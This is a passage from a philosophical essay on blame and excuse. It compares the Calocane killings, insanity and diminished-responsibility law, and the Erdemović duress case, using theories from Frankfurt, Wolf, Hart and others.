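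I agree with Blomberg about the hirer, because someone who sets out to have a particular person killed and succeeds has done what he meant to do. Kaiserman's complaint seems much stronger for the person holding the baby. Blomberg also suggests that Stringer may have committed a further wrong by corrupting Omar and turning him into a murderer. This applies even more strongly to Billy, because he chose a boy of fifteen. If he had hired a forty-year-old professional, he would be just as much to blame for Subasi's death, but he wouldn't also have ruined a child's life.

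## The killer in psychosis

Shortly before 4 a.m. on 13 June 2023, Valdo Calocane stabbed two 19-year-old students, Barnaby Webber and Grace O'Malley-Kumar, to death as they walked home through Nottingham after a night out. About an hour later he killed Ian Coates, a 65-year-old school caretaker, stole his van and drove it into three people in the city centre, one of whom suffered a serious brain injury. He knew none of the six victims. He had travelled from London the evening before with knives in his bag, switched off his phone and hidden in an alley until the students came past. He seems to have acted at least as deliberately as Gayle, the teenage hitman, and he never disputed that he meant to kill.

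According to the Court of Appeal's *R v Calocane* (2024), Calocane had no convictions and no apparent mental illness before 2019. In May 2020, as a student in Nottingham, he became convinced that someone was holding his mother prisoner in a neighbour's home, and he broke down a door to reach her. Police arrested and released him, and about an hour later he broke down another door. Doctors diagnosed paranoid schizophrenia that summer. He heard voices, believed that MI6 and his housemates were spying on him, and felt that somebody else was controlling his thoughts. In 2021 he went to MI5's headquarters and asked the staff to arrest him. He went into hospital four times in less than two years and repeatedly stopped taking his medication after he left. In September 2022 the mental health team lost touch with him and discharged him to his GP.

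On the evening before the attacks he told his brother by phone that he wasn't ill and that the voices in his head belonged to "intelligent people" who were making threats. He also sent files about his belief that someone was watching and controlling his brain. After killing the two students he rang again and told his brother to take the family out of the country. The sentencing judge accepted that he thought the voices were controlling him and could harm his family if he disobeyed.

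### The plea and the sentence

English law gives a mentally ill killer two possible defences. Insanity is a complete defence and leads to a special verdict of not guilty. Diminished responsibility is a partial defence that reduces murder to manslaughter, so a life sentence is no longer mandatory. To rely on it, the defendant must prove, on the balance of probabilities, that he had an abnormality of mental functioning arising from a recognised medical condition. The abnormality must have substantially impaired his ability to understand what he was doing, to form a rational judgment or to control himself, and must have been at least a significant cause of the killing.

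All four psychiatrists who reported on Calocane, two for each side, concluded that he met this test. Nigel Blackwood, a prosecution expert, interviewed him for five hours and found that psychosis had substantially impaired both his judgment and his self-control. One defence expert also thought he was insane. The other three disagreed, and Blackwood said explicitly that Calocane had known what he was doing was wrong.

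The families of the dead doubted these conclusions, and after they met the Prime Minister, the Attorney General asked HMCPSI, the prosecution service's inspectorate, to examine the case. Its report, *An inspection of Crown Prosecution Service actions in the Valdo Calocane case* (2024), sets out the evidence against these conclusions. Calocane slowed down for speed humps and hid from passing cars while he was trying to break into a hostel. A few hours before the killings, he had stood near several young people on a tram without touching them. He apparently also told Blackwood that he had resisted voices urging him to hurt people until he reached the road where he met the students. The families asked how he could have decided not to kill some people and yet have had so little control over killing others.

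Blackwood answered that Calocane had been fighting an overwhelming psychosis, which he managed to hold off on the tram but not when he met his victims. Richard Latham, the prosecution's second expert, added that someone can make some decisions sensibly while psychosis drives others. This doesn't prove that Calocane lacked self-control, because the main sign that he couldn't resist when he met his victims is that he attacked them. The finding about his judgment has much stronger support. Medical records had documented the same delusions for three years, and he wrote about them to his brother hours before the attack, when there was no court case to influence. The experts also looked for signs that he was faking and found none.

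The prosecution accepted the manslaughter pleas, and HMCPSI concluded that it was right to do so. A judge would probably have stopped a murder trial, because no properly directed jury could have rejected such one-sided evidence.

At the sentencing hearing in January 2024, the judge, Mr Justice Turner, had to choose between two orders. A hospital order with restrictions would keep Calocane in a secure hospital with no fixed end, and he could leave only with the agreement of the Justice Secretary or a tribunal. A "hybrid" order would combine a life sentence with treatment, so he would go on to prison if he recovered. The prosecution wanted the hybrid order because it includes punishment. Turner chose the hospital order. Psychiatrists had told him that prison staff couldn't compel Calocane to take his medication, and that a probation officer might miss the early signs of a relapse.

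The Solicitor General asked the Court of Appeal to find the sentence unduly lenient, arguing among other things that Calocane had planned the attack and bought knives for it. The court refused in May 2024. It called the argument about planning "misconceived" because the planning was part of the psychotic episode. It accepted that he kept some responsibility, at what Blackwood had called the "lower end of the spectrum", but held that Turner was entitled to find punishment unnecessary. The court said that if Calocane had been well, the judge would doubtless have been considering a sentence under which he would never leave prison. Under the sentence he did receive, the court thought he would very probably spend the rest of his life in a secure hospital.

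The word "manslaughter" upset the families as much as the sentence did. The convictions were also odd, because Calocane was guilty of attempting to murder the three people who survived but not of murdering the three who died. The Law Commission's *Homicide Offences* (2026), a consultation paper on reforming the law in England and Wales, explains that partial defences exist mainly to spare less culpable killers the mandatory life sentence for murder. Attempted murder doesn't carry that sentence, so judges can allow for mental illness when they decide the punishment. The commission proposes a new verdict, "murder with a partial defence", for people like Calocane who intended to kill, and the judge would still be free to choose the sentence.

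The Nottingham Inquiry, a public inquiry into the attacks and the events leading up to them, heard evidence from February to June 2026. Anthony Rogers, HMCPSI's chief inspector, told it that a verdict of second-degree murder might have been more understandable to the families, as Emms (2026) reported in *The Nottingham Inquiry hears that Valdo Calocane charge 'more understandable'*. The inquiry heard closing submissions in September and had not reported by the end of November. According to the Royal College of Psychiatrists' *RCPsych comments on Nottingham Inquiry* (2026), the inquiry's final report should appear by May 2027.

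All these proposals about labels assume that Calocane's illness made him less to blame. The Court of Appeal thought the key question in deciding whether to punish someone like him was how strongly the illness was linked to the crime, and the experts agreed that he would not have attacked anyone if he had been well. But Gayle might never have shot Gulistan Subasi if he had grown up in a different family. If determinism is true, every killing has causes without which it wouldn't have happened. So the illness can't excuse Calocane merely because it caused the killings. The excuse must lie in what the illness did to his mind.

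### Knowing that it is wrong

The oldest answer in English law is that mental illness excuses a killer when it takes away knowledge. In 1843 Daniel M'Naghten, who believed that the Tories were persecuting him, shot dead the Prime Minister's private secretary. A jury acquitted him as insane, and after a public outcry the House of Lords asked the judges to state the law. Under their rules, a defendant counts as sane until he proves otherwise. To prove insanity, he has to show that a disease of the mind gave him such a defect of reason that he didn't know what he was doing, or didn't know that it was wrong.

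These rules still apply and are narrow. The Court of Appeal's *R v Keal* (2022) concerns Jonathan Keal, who attacked his father, mother and 91-year-old grandmother one night in September 2018 with weapons including knives and a cricket bat. All three survived. While attacking his mother he shouted, "I'm sorry this isn't me it's the devil". Four psychiatrists agreed that he was psychotic and deluded and that he knew what he was physically doing, but they split two to two on whether he could tell that it was wrong.

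One prosecution expert reasoned that if Keal thought he was obeying the devil, he must have realised that the orders were wicked. A defence expert replied that a man can be sorry for what he is doing and still feel compelled to do it, and that the feeling of compulsion comes and goes during a psychotic episode.

The trial judge told the jury to ask whether Keal knew that the attacks were against the law. The jury found him guilty of three attempted murders. On appeal, his barrister argued that the jury should have asked whether Keal believed he had any choice. He relied partly on the judges' 1843 answer that a court should treat a deluded man as if the facts he imagined were real. If the devil really had taken Keal over, he argued, the attacks would have been the devil's acts. More broadly, he argued that guilt depends on the capacity to choose, so knowing that an act is wrong does not make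 a man guilty if his delusion has taken away his choice.

The court rejected the appeal. *Insanity Plea not for D believing he had no choice*, a case note, records that the insanity defence is not open to someone who knew that the act was wrong but believed he had no choice. In *Crime brief*, Walbank (2022) connects the ruling with the fact that English law has no defence of "irresistible impulse". Bettinson (2022) notes that critics complain that the insanity defence leaves out people whose illness destroys their rational thought or self-control but not their knowledge.

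Their complaint is strong. If Keal had killed his father, he could have pleaded diminished responsibility, which covers loss of judgment and self-control. Because his father lived, Keal had only the insanity defence, which failed. He then received the same kind of hospital order as Calocane, so the court convicted him and then, in effect, treated him as a patient. Blame surely requires knowledge of right and wrong, but it is hard to believe that this is the only requirement mental illness can remove.

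### The philosophers' brief in *Kahler*

Some American states have gone further the other way. Kansas has had no separate insanity defence since the 1990s. Defendants can use evidence of mental illness to show that they lacked the intention a crime requires, or to ask for a lighter sentence after conviction. A man who shoots someone he thinks is a tree isn't guilty of murder in Kansas, but a man who intentionally kills a person because of a delusion is.

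James Kahler challenged this law after a Kansas jury convicted him of murder and sentenced him to death. In 2009, when he was severely depressed and his wife was divorcing him, he went to the house where she and the children were staying and shot her, her grandmother and his two teenage daughters, but let his son run away.

In the *Brief of Philosophy Professors as Amici Curiae in Support of Petitioner*, a group of philosophers and legal scholars advised the Supreme Court to strike the law down. They argued that intending a crime is necessary but not sufficient for responsibility. Someone who commits a crime because of a terrible threat intends to commit it, but he has an excuse because the threat led him to form that intention. He would have no excuse if he had formed the same intention out of greed. Courts therefore have to look at where an intention came from. The professors then compared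 people who murder for profit with people who kill because of a severe disorder, and described two marks of full responsibility that the second group may lack.

A killer is responsible only if he had a fair opportunity to avoid the wrong. Someone who kills for money could have examined his motives and chosen to act differently. Severe mental illness can distort a person's judgment so much that he sees a crime as his only option, and then the threat of punishment can't deter him.

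The other mark is disregard for other people. When a man kills his family for the insurance money, we can infer that he cares more about money than about their lives. We can't safely infer similar disregard in someone whose intention to kill came from a severe disorder, because his behaviour reflects the disorder and may reveal nothing about how he weighs other people's interests.

The professors claimed only that *some* people with severe mental illness lack these marks. Calocane fits the description well. He believed that his family was in danger, he had lost the ability to test that belief, and nothing in his life before the illness suggested indifference to strangers. Kahler fits it less well. He shot people with whom he had a bitter family quarrel and spared one of them. Depression may have left him unable to see another way out, but his anger may well have played a part too.

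Determinism is a bigger problem for the first mark than for the second. An incompatibilist will say that if the past and the laws of nature settled what Gayle would do, he had no more real opportunity to step back than Calocane did. The professors would need Wallace's reply that Gayle had a general power to reflect and be moved by reasons, even though he was never going to use it that night. The second mark doesn't depend on what anyone could have done. Gayle's act expressed contempt for a woman's life even if its causes went back to before his birth, and this still distinguishes him from Calocane.

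In March 2020 the Supreme Court ruled against Kahler by six votes to three. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that the Constitution doesn't require states to adopt any particular test of insanity, partly because lawyers and doctors have disagreed about insanity for centuries. Stephen Breyer, dissenting, imagined two people with psychosis who each kill a man. One thinks the man is a dog, and the other thinks a dog has ordered him to kill the man. Kansas would acquit the first and convict the second, although it is hard to see any moral difference between them. The majority ruled on what states may do and didn't hold that the second killer deserves blame.

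### What the theories make of it

On Frankfurt's hierarchical view, the test is whether a person wants to be moved by the desire that moves him. The psychotic gunman in the car park wants to protect his children and, like any parent, wants that desire to move him. He passes the test, as the willing addict does, yet hardly anyone would blame him. Keal, who kept saying that he didn't want to do it, fails it. The hierarchical view is therefore wrong about the gunman, whom an English jury could acquit, and it would excuse Keal, whom an English jury convicted.

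A defender of the view can reply that the gunman has a separate excuse because he was mistaken about the facts. That reply works for the gunman, but a delusion can affect more of the mind than a single belief. During an episode, a man may come to believe that he has a sacred duty to kill, while knowing exactly whom he is killing and what the law is. His higher-order desires also come from the illness, so his approval of his motive can't show that the motive is truly his.

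Fischer and Ravizza's account of control does better. Their requirement on *reacting* to reasons is weak, and Calocane would probably meet it, since he held back on the tram and stopped when a car went past. But they also require that the pattern of reasons a person recognises be at least minimally grounded in reality. Calocane's wasn't, because although he could see that a car was a reason to hide and that a threat to his family was a serious matter, no evidence could persuade him that there was no threat. Blackwood came to much the same conclusion, saying that Calocane had not been planning "in the abstract rational sense".

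Susan Wolf makes the connection with sanity explicit in the 1987 paper that contains the example of JoJo, a dictator's cruel son. Starting from the M'Naghten rules, she describes a sane person as having at least a minimal ability to know and appreciate the world as it is. This includes knowing the facts, such as whether anyone is really threatening his family, and knowing what matters, such as that other people's suffering is bad. Wolf adds this sanity condition to the requirement that an act come from the agent's own deepest values. Calocane fails the condition because he gets the facts wrong, while JoJo has his facts straight but fails it because he can't see that torture is wrong.

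Wolf designed the condition to meet the objection that no one creates his own deepest self. She agrees that nobody does, and that being sane is a matter of luck. But a sane person can notice that some of his values are bad and try to change them, and she thinks that is all the control over ourselves that responsibility requires. A person can have this control whether or not determinism is true.

The half of the condition that applies to JoJo is more controversial than the half that applies to Calocane. Wolf suggests that slave owners in the 1850s and Germans who grew up under the Nazis may also have been less than fully responsible, if their societies left them unable to see that their values were wrong. Many philosophers think this excuses far too much, and Talbert, as described in the last section, thinks JoJo's victims have every reason to resent him. This half of the condition also assumes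 that there are correct values that a person can fail to see. These disputes don't affect Calocane's case, because everyone in them agrees that the voices threatening his family were not real.

Libertarians have surprisingly little to add, because the requirement that separates the two killers is one they share with compatibilists. Kane and other libertarians think a responsible agent must not only make undetermined choices but also choose for reasons and be able to grasp them. If human choices are undetermined in the way Kane describes, Gayle's and Calocane's may both have been. Calocane's looks more like one of Kane's self-forming actions, since he struggled with the voices for hours before he gave in, whereas Gayle doesn't seem to have hesitated. If an undetermined choice were enough for responsibility, Calocane might be *more* to blame than the boy who killed for money, which is absurd.

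### The sceptic's quarantine

Responsibility sceptics think that neither Gayle nor Calocane deserves blame in the basic sense, but they can still treat the two differently. Pereboom and the philosopher Gregg Caruso have developed the comparison between detention and quarantine into a fairly full theory, based on the right to protect ourselves and others from serious harm. This right allows us to confine dangerous offenders, but not to restrict their liberty more than the danger requires. We also have to try to make them safe to release and, as Caruso especially stresses, we should tackle the causes of their becoming dangerous, much as a public health service tries to prevent epidemics.

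On this model, the two killers need different treatment because different things make them dangerous. Gayle can follow an argument, imagine his victim's life and respond to incentives. Pereboom thinks it makes sense to confront someone like him with what he did, as a moral protest that may change him. Confronting Calocane during a psychotic episode would be useless. He needs antipsychotic drugs first, and perhaps conversation about the killings later.

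His sentence is close to what Pereboom and Caruso want. The judgment in his appeal quotes an earlier ruling that a hospital order is for rehabilitation and public protection, and "is not concerned with punishment". He will stay in hospital for as long as he is dangerous. A sceptic would criticise English law for not putting Gayle in a similar institution.

If danger alone decides how long we detain people, as in this model, Calocane may well lose his liberty for longer than Gayle, although he is much less to blame by ordinary moral standards. A sceptic can accept this, because we also isolate an innocent carrier of a deadly disease for longer than we jail a thief.

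It is harder to accept that the state might confine people who have done nothing. In his statement to the inquiry, Blackwood cited research which found that men with schizophrenia are about 17 times as likely as other men to commit homicide. But fewer than one in four of these men commit any violence over 35 years, and far fewer commit homicide. Locking them all up would harm a great many people to prevent a few killings. Caruso answers that liberty should carry great weight, and that predictions of this kind are much too unreliable to justify detention. That is a good answer for now, but it depends on the predictions remaining unreliable. Believers in desert can object more simply that an innocent man does not deserve prison, although they too allow doctors to detain some patients who have committed no crime.

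### Delusions that don't excuse

A diagnosis is not in itself an excuse. Matt King and Joshua May argued in *Moral Responsibility and Mental Illness* (2018) that it is a mistake to think that mental disorder generally reduces responsibility, because disorders affect behaviour in too many ways. A man who believes that his neighbours are poisoning his water may also cheat on his taxes for reasons unrelated to the delusion. Even when a symptom does influence an act, we have to ask whether it removed something that blame requires, such as knowledge or control. On their view, we should examine each act and each symptom, because we can conclude very little from the diagnosis alone.

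The judges of 1843 reasoned similarly about delusions. They said that a man who kills someone he imagines is trying to kill him should escape punishment, as he would have acted in self-defence if he had been right. But a man who kills in revenge because he imagines that the victim has damaged his reputation is punishable, since revenge would have been no defence even if the damage had been real.

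If a killer's belief had been true, would the killing have been right? The philosopher Lisa Bortolotti and her colleagues Matthew Broome and Matteo Mameli discussed this kind of question in 2014 in connection with Anders Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011. One pair of court psychiatrists diagnosed him with paranoid schizophrenia, a second pair disagreed, and the court held him responsible. Breivik claimed to belong to a secret order of knights defending Europe against Islam. Even if this was a delusion, it wouldn't have excused him, because shooting teenagers at a political summer camp would still have been monstrous if the order had been real. The wickedness of what he did came from his values and didn't depend on his factual beliefs. Bortolotti and her colleagues concluded that having delusions is neither necessary nor sufficient for criminal insanity.

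The question has a clear answer for the gunman in the car park, who would have been saving his children's lives if he had been right. The answer is less clear for Calocane. If powerful people really had been threatening his family, killing three innocent strangers to satisfy them would still have been wrong, although many people would feel some sympathy for a man in that position. Taken at face value, then, his delusion would give him the same excuse as someone acting under a real threat, and the law doesn't accept that excuse for murder.

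But this takes the delusion too much at face value. The 1843 judges assumed that the man had a "partial delusion only" and was otherwise sane. A sane man who got such threats would doubt them, ask for proof or go to the police, and he would ask how killing a caretaker could help. Calocane did none of this, at least by then, and Blackwood told the inspectors that the psychosis affected everything. Bortolotti's question is a good way to find out whether a deluded killer also had bad values, which matters most in a case like Breivik's. In a case like Calocane's, it matters more how much of the person's judgment the illness has destroyed, and the question can't measure that.

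### Refusing medication

We blame a drunk driver who hits a child running into the road, even if he was too drunk to stop in time, because he was sober when he started drinking. Philosophers call this tracing. Someone who lacks control when he acts may still be responsible because of an earlier choice that he did control. Calocane's doctors told him in June 2020 to take his medication for at least six to nine months and to ask for advice before stopping. He stopped within weeks. In September 2021 police and health staff entered his flat and found a bag of unused medication going back to February. If he chose to be untreated, perhaps he is to blame for what he did as a result.

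The guideline for English judges requires them to consider this, and Turner did. He accepted Blackwood's opinion that Calocane's failure to take the medication was "not a culpable omission", because it came from his lack of insight into his illness, which is a symptom of schizophrenia. In August 2021 Calocane told staff that he had never been ill and that the mental health services had created the voices. From his point of view he was refusing drugs from the people who were tormenting him. So the illness had damaged his earlier choice to refuse medication as well as his later choice to kill.

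Tracing also requires that the person could have foreseen roughly what his earlier choice might lead to. The drunk driver knows that people who drive drunk can run others over. Calocane had attacked a police officer in 2021 and two warehouse colleagues a few weeks before the killings, so with insight he would have seen that he became violent when untreated. But Blackwood wrote in his statement that even psychiatrists could have predicted only some violence, not violence on this scale.

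The argument would be much stronger against a patient who recovered from psychosis, understood that she had stabbed someone while ill, and then stopped her treatment without telling anybody because she disliked the weight she had gained. If she relapsed and killed someone, she would be seriously at fault, but it is still not clear that she would be to blame for murder. She never decided to kill anyone while she was well, and her decision to stop treatment looks more like recklessness. The families also raised the possibility that drugs had caused Calocane's state, and nobody had taken samples that could rule this out. But his symptoms continued for months in custody, long after any drug would have left his body.

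His refusals also raise the question of whether the people treating him could have done more. Dr Tuhina Lloyd, his community consultant, told the inquiry that her team had no power to make him attend appointments or accept treatment. Blackwood thought that longer stays in hospital, injections of long-acting medication and a community treatment order, which lets doctors recall a patient to hospital, would have reduced the risk. He blamed an underfunded system more than any individual. If he is right, other people could have prevented the killings. But Calocane is less to blame because of his illness, and would be even if everyone who treated him had behaved perfectly. Their failures don't reduce his blame any further, just as the gang leader's role in hiring Gayle didn't reduce Gayle's.

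### Whose act was it?

People sometimes explain the excuse by saying that the illness did the killing, not the man. Keal said something similar when he blamed the devil. Strawson included "he wasn't himself" among the ordinary pleas, and for an illness that comes on suddenly and then passes, that plea can be nearly right.

Calocane's killings seem to have been his own acts, in the sense that he intended to kill and nobody physically forced him. He carried out the killings over about an hour and a half, adjusting to circumstances as he went. Gary Watson's distinction between attributability and accountability allows us to say that the killings were his in this sense while denying that others may fairly punish him for them. It is less clear whether they were also his in Watson's fuller sense, in which an act expresses what a person values. Every known act of violence in his life was closely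 connected with a psychotic episode, so the killings probably reveal little about the values he had when he was well. But he has lived with his delusional beliefs for years, he insists that they are true, and the illness is likely to last all his life. Perhaps by 2023 those beliefs had become part of who he was.

Even if the killer's beliefs had been thoroughly his own, it would be unfair to blame him much for acting on them, because he couldn't examine them the way other people examine theirs. Wolf similarly thinks we should hesitate to blame JoJo for his cruelty, even though it is thoroughly his own.

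There is also a reason to be wary of saying that psychotic patients don't really act. One of the defence psychiatrists in Keal's case pointed out that some people who hear voices ordering them to do things refuse to obey. They deserve credit for this, often a great deal, and they could hardly deserve it if everything they did during an episode were attributable to the illness rather than to them. If Calocane did resist the voices on the tram, then resisting was something he did, and so was giving in to them later. In the same way, a man who holds up a heavy beam until his strength gives out has still dropped it, whether or not anyone could have held it for longer.

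## The soldier who kills under threat

Dražen Erdemović killed strangers because someone had threatened to shoot him, whereas the threat to his family that led Valdo Calocane to kill strangers was imaginary.

In July 1995, during the war in Bosnia, the Bosnian Serb army captured Srebrenica, a United Nations safe area, and shot thousands of Muslim men it had taken prisoner. Erdemović was a 23-year-old private in that army, although he was a Croat. On the morning of 16 July his commanders sent him and seven other soldiers to a farm near the village of Pilica. They learned only on arrival that they were to shoot civilians who would be brought by bus from Srebrenica. By his own account, Erdemović refused. The man in charge, Brano Gojković, told him that if he felt sorry for the prisoners he could hand over his rifle and line up with them.

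He gave in. Military police took the men off the buses in groups of ten and stood them in a field with their backs to the squad. The shooting lasted from about ten in the morning until three in the afternoon. Erdemović estimated that about 1,200 men and boys died and that he killed about seventy of them. He tried to save one man, who said he had rescued Serbs, but Gojković wanted no witnesses. Then a lieutenant colonel ordered the squad to kill another 500 men in a public building in Pilica. Erdemović refused again, and this time three comrades backed him. He took no part, but other soldiers killed the 500.

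### The charges and the sentences

Erdemović told his story to a journalist, and the Serbian authorities arrested him. In March 1996 they handed him over to the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), a United Nations court in The Hague. Its prosecutors knew nothing about the killings at the farm until he described them. They charged him with a crime against humanity or, alternatively, with murder in violation of the laws of war. He pleaded guilty to the first charge, but added that he'd had to do it.

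In the ICTY's *The Prosecutor v. Drazen Erdemovic* (1996), the judges who first sentenced Erdemovic accepted that extreme duress might in principle be a complete defence, but said he had offered only his own word as evidence of the threat. They made allowance for his youth, low rank, remorse and help to the prosecutors, and sentenced him to ten years in prison. His lawyer complained that they had believed his word about the shooting but not about the threat.

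In ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Dražen Erdemović* (1997), the appeal judges ruled three to two that duress is not a complete defence for a soldier who kills innocent people, although it can reduce his sentence. They also voted four to one to send the case back, because Erdemović hadn't understood what he was giving up by pleading guilty. In January 1998 he pleaded guilty to the war crime instead, and the prosecution agreed that he had acted under threat of death. Both sides proposed a seven-year sentence. In ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Dražen Erdemović* (1998), a new panel found a real risk that he would have died if he had disobeyed, and sentenced him to five years.

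Gayle, who shot one woman, got a minimum of twenty years. The difference between the sentences doesn't show how much the threat counted, because the judges also gave Erdemović a great deal of credit for confessing before anyone was looking for him and for testifying against the Bosnian Serb leaders. But the judges who ruled against him on duress did think the threat counted in his favour. The *Joint Separate Opinion of Judge McDonald and Judge Vohrah* (1997) surveyed laws from around the world and found general agreement that a person who commits a crime under threat of death is less to blame for it.

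### A sane man weighing his options

Erdemović's lawyer argued at first that the threat had taken away his client's free will, so the killings expressed only the commander's will. The judges found no evidence for this. Psychiatrists diagnosed Erdemović with post-traumatic stress in 1996, but it was a consequence of the massacre.

His behaviour that day suggests that his mind was working normally. At the farm he saw that the killing was wrong and said so, but he also saw that he would probably be killed if he refused, so he obeyed. When he got the second order, three men supported him, which made refusing less dangerous, and he refused. The 1998 judges concluded that he could take a stand "once he had weighed up his options". This is better evidence of reasons-responsiveness than philosophers usually get from real cases, because he changed his behaviour within hours when the reasons changed.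 Much of this evidence comes from his own testimony, but investigators confirmed many of the other things he told them.

English judges have long described duress in the same way. One, quoted by McDonald and Vohrah, called giving in to a threat "a calculated decision to do what he knows to be wrong".

The explanations that worked for Calocane don't work for Erdemović, who wasn't mistaken about the facts or about morality and could act on what he knew. He also passes Frankfurt's test if he wanted to be moved by his wish to get home to his wife and baby son. Yet most people would blame him far less than a mercenary beside him who shot seventy men for a fee. If both men had the same capacities, the difference in blame must come from the situations they faced or from what their acts expressed.

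### The lesser evil

Perhaps the threat made the shooting less wrong, or not wrong at all. Stephen (1997), in *Separate and Dissenting Opinion of Judge Stephen*, pointed out that the prisoners were going to die whatever Erdemović did, so his choice was "between many lives or many lives plus one, his own". On that count, shooting led to one death fewer than refusing would have.

Cassese (1997), in *Separate and Dissenting Opinion of Judge Cassese*, stated the point as a legal rule. Duress is a defence if the threat is immediate and grave, there is no other way to avert it, the crime is not out of proportion to the threatened harm, and the accused did not bring the situation on himself. He thought killing an innocent person would almost never be proportionate, but might be when the victim was certain to die anyway.

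The factual claim is hard to dispute. When Erdemović and three others refused to shoot the 500 men in Pilica, those men still died. But the moral claim would justify too much. Suppose the people who wanted Gulistan Subasi dead had kept a second boy ready in case Gayle said no. She would have died either way, so by the same reasoning Gayle's shot made nothing worse and left him £200 better off. Nobody thinks this would justify killing her. And if a killing is harmless whenever someone else would have done it, each man in the squad could point to the others, and none of them would have wronged the 1,200 victims.

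If a prisoner had grabbed a rifle and shot Erdemović to save himself, the prisoner would have done nothing wrong. It would be odd to say that Erdemović, who was about to shoot him in the back, was doing nothing wrong either. Some philosophers accept that two people can both be justified in fighting each other, but Erdemović doesn't seem to have thought he was justified. He insisted on pleading guilty against his lawyer's advice, which Stephen took as an expression of moral guilt.

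McDonald and Vohrah refused to decide the case by counting lives. They relied on an old English rule, stated by the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone, that a threatened man "ought rather to die himself than escape by the murder of an innocent". They called their version an absolute moral postulate. If they are right, the threat didn't justify the killings, even though Erdemović couldn't have saved anyone by refusing.

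A weaker claim is that the threat partly justified the killings. A reason can be too weak to make an act right and still make it less wrong, as when someone breaks a promise for a fairly good reason. The mercenary had only his fee to weigh against seventy lives, whereas Erdemović had his own life and his family's future. This may be true, but it can't be the majority's explanation, because an absolute rule doesn't allow even partial justification. The majority judges cite "human frailty" as grounds for reducing the sentence, and frailty is an excuse, not a justification.

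German law also treats duress as an excuse. Under its criminal code, someone who commits a wrongful act to escape an unavoidable danger to life acts "without culpability", but only if the danger is to himself, a dependant or someone close to him. This restriction makes sense if the law is allowing for how hard it is to let a brother die, but it would be hard to explain as part of a justification, since a stranger's life is worth as much as a brother's.

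### A fair opportunity to refuse

The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained excuses in terms of fairness. In *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968) he argued that punishing people is fair only if, when they acted, they had the normal capacities for obeying the law and a fair opportunity to use them. The philosophers who advised the US Supreme Court in Kahler's case relied on this idea when they took duress as their model excuse.

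David Brink argues in *Fair Opportunity and Responsibility* (2021) that responsibility has two parts, normative competence and situational control. Normative competence is the ability to recognise reasons and govern one's conduct by them, much as in Fischer and Ravizza's theory. A person lacks situational control when his circumstances deprive him of a fair chance to do the right thing. Calocane's illness damaged his competence. Erdemović kept his competence, but the threat took away much of his situational control. Both parts come in degrees, so a threat can reduce blame without removing it.

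Erdemović did have an opportunity to refuse, since he could have put down his rifle. If the opportunity was unfair, it must be because refusing would have required a greater sacrifice than other people could reasonably ask of him. How much they can ask depends on how serious the wrong is. A cashier needn't die to protect a till, but a man should accept a broken arm rather than kill a stranger.

The majority's rule implies that no threat is terrible enough to make killing an innocent person right. Critics think it demands heroism. In a South African case that McDonald and Vohrah discuss, a judge said that ordinary people value their own lives above those of others, and that the criminal law shouldn't hold a threatened man to a higher standard. McDonald and Vohrah answered that a law doesn't demand heroism if it reduces the sentence of someone who fails to be a hero, in some cases to nothing.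 They added that one can expect more courage from soldiers, who must have foreseen that they might die. Cassese replied that, however light the sentence, a conviction means the court thinks the man should have behaved differently.

But that is what people usually think of someone with an excuse. He should have acted differently, but it would be unfair to blame him much for failing to. "Die rather than kill" is a rule about what to do, and one can accept it without thinking that everyone who breaks it is equally to blame. Cassese's objection is stronger against the conviction than against the rule, because courts normally acquit people whose excuse is complete.

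The majority also worried that if threats excused killing, a commander could protect his men from prosecution by threatening them all. This may be a good reason to convict people like Erdemović, but it concerns the effects of convicting them and has no bearing on what they deserve in the basic sense.

McDonald and Vohrah argue more convincingly that if duress excuses because an ordinary person would have given in, it should also excuse a father who shoots a prisoner to save his child, even if the prisoner would otherwise have lived. Most fathers would find it just as hard to refuse. The judges called it a "half-way house" to excuse only killers whose victims would have died anyway. Someone who accepts Hart's account should accept this point and grant that the father also has a strong excuse. His act may still be worse than Erdemović's, because he takes a life that he could have spared.

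A person can also lose his excuse by voluntarily entering the situation in which he is threatened. Erdemović had volunteered for the 10th Sabotage Detachment, the unit that went to the farm, and Cassese wanted a trial court to determine whether he knew, or should have known, that it intended to commit war crimes. The 1998 judges noted his explanation that he chose the unit because it included other non-Serbs and blew up artillery, not people, and they accepted that it had no reputation for brutality at the time. He stayed after new nationalist soldiers and a new commander had arrived by October 1994. That may have been imprudent, but it is very different from foreseeing a massacre.

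### What the shooting expressed

Erdemović and the mercenary may also differ in the quality of their wills. The mercenary's act shows that he values seventy lives less than his fee. Erdemović protested, tried to save one of the victims, and refused the next order when he had some support.

This explanation handles one kind of case better than fair opportunity does. Suppose a third soldier in the squad hated Muslims and was looking forward to the shooting, and that Gojković threatened him too. He would also have died if he had refused, so his opportunity to refuse was no fairer than Erdemović's. But the threat played no part in his decision, so it is hard to see why it should reduce his blame. Frankfurt argued in 1969 that a threat excuses a person only if he acts because of it. Cassese came close to this view when he said that a court should ask whether the accused wanted the crime to happen,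 and that an early confession is evidence that he didn't.

On the majority's view, someone with proper regard for the prisoners would have died rather than shoot them. If so, Erdemović showed too little regard for them, and some blame remains. But wanting to live, or wanting his son to have a father, isn't contempt. It also matters that the prisoners would have been killed anyway, though this didn't justify killing them. A man who kills to save himself when his refusal would have saved seventy people puts his own life above all of theirs. Erdemović had no reason to think his death would save anybody, so his choice shows much less about how he valued them.

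Fair opportunity and quality of will are closely connected. We can't tell how much disregard an act shows without knowing what harm the person would have faced for refusing, and the threat of that harm excuses them only if it is why they acted. Together, the two ideas explain why Erdemović is less to blame than the mercenary, even if he was wrong to shoot.

### An open choice

If anybody ever makes an undetermined choice, Erdemović probably made one at the farm. He had powerful reasons on both sides and he hesitated, as people do in Kane's self-forming actions. Even if nothing in the past or the laws of nature settled what he would do, we would still blame him less than the mercenary, so a lack of undetermined freedom can't be what reduces his blame. If events before his birth had instead settled that he would shoot, the threat would seem to reduce his blame just as much.

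Compatibilists use duress to answer a common argument against them, that we already excuse people who couldn't have done otherwise and that determinism would extend the same excuse to everyone. Wallace replies that we never excuse people for that reason alone. Duress supports his answer, because the person under threat can do otherwise and we excuse him anyway. Hart had argued in the 1950s that excuses resemble the conditions that make a contract invalid. A person who signs at gunpoint has chosen to sign, but the law won't hold him to the contract. Hart thought people would have good reason to want such protections even if determinism were true, because they let people determine, through their own choices, what the law may do to them.

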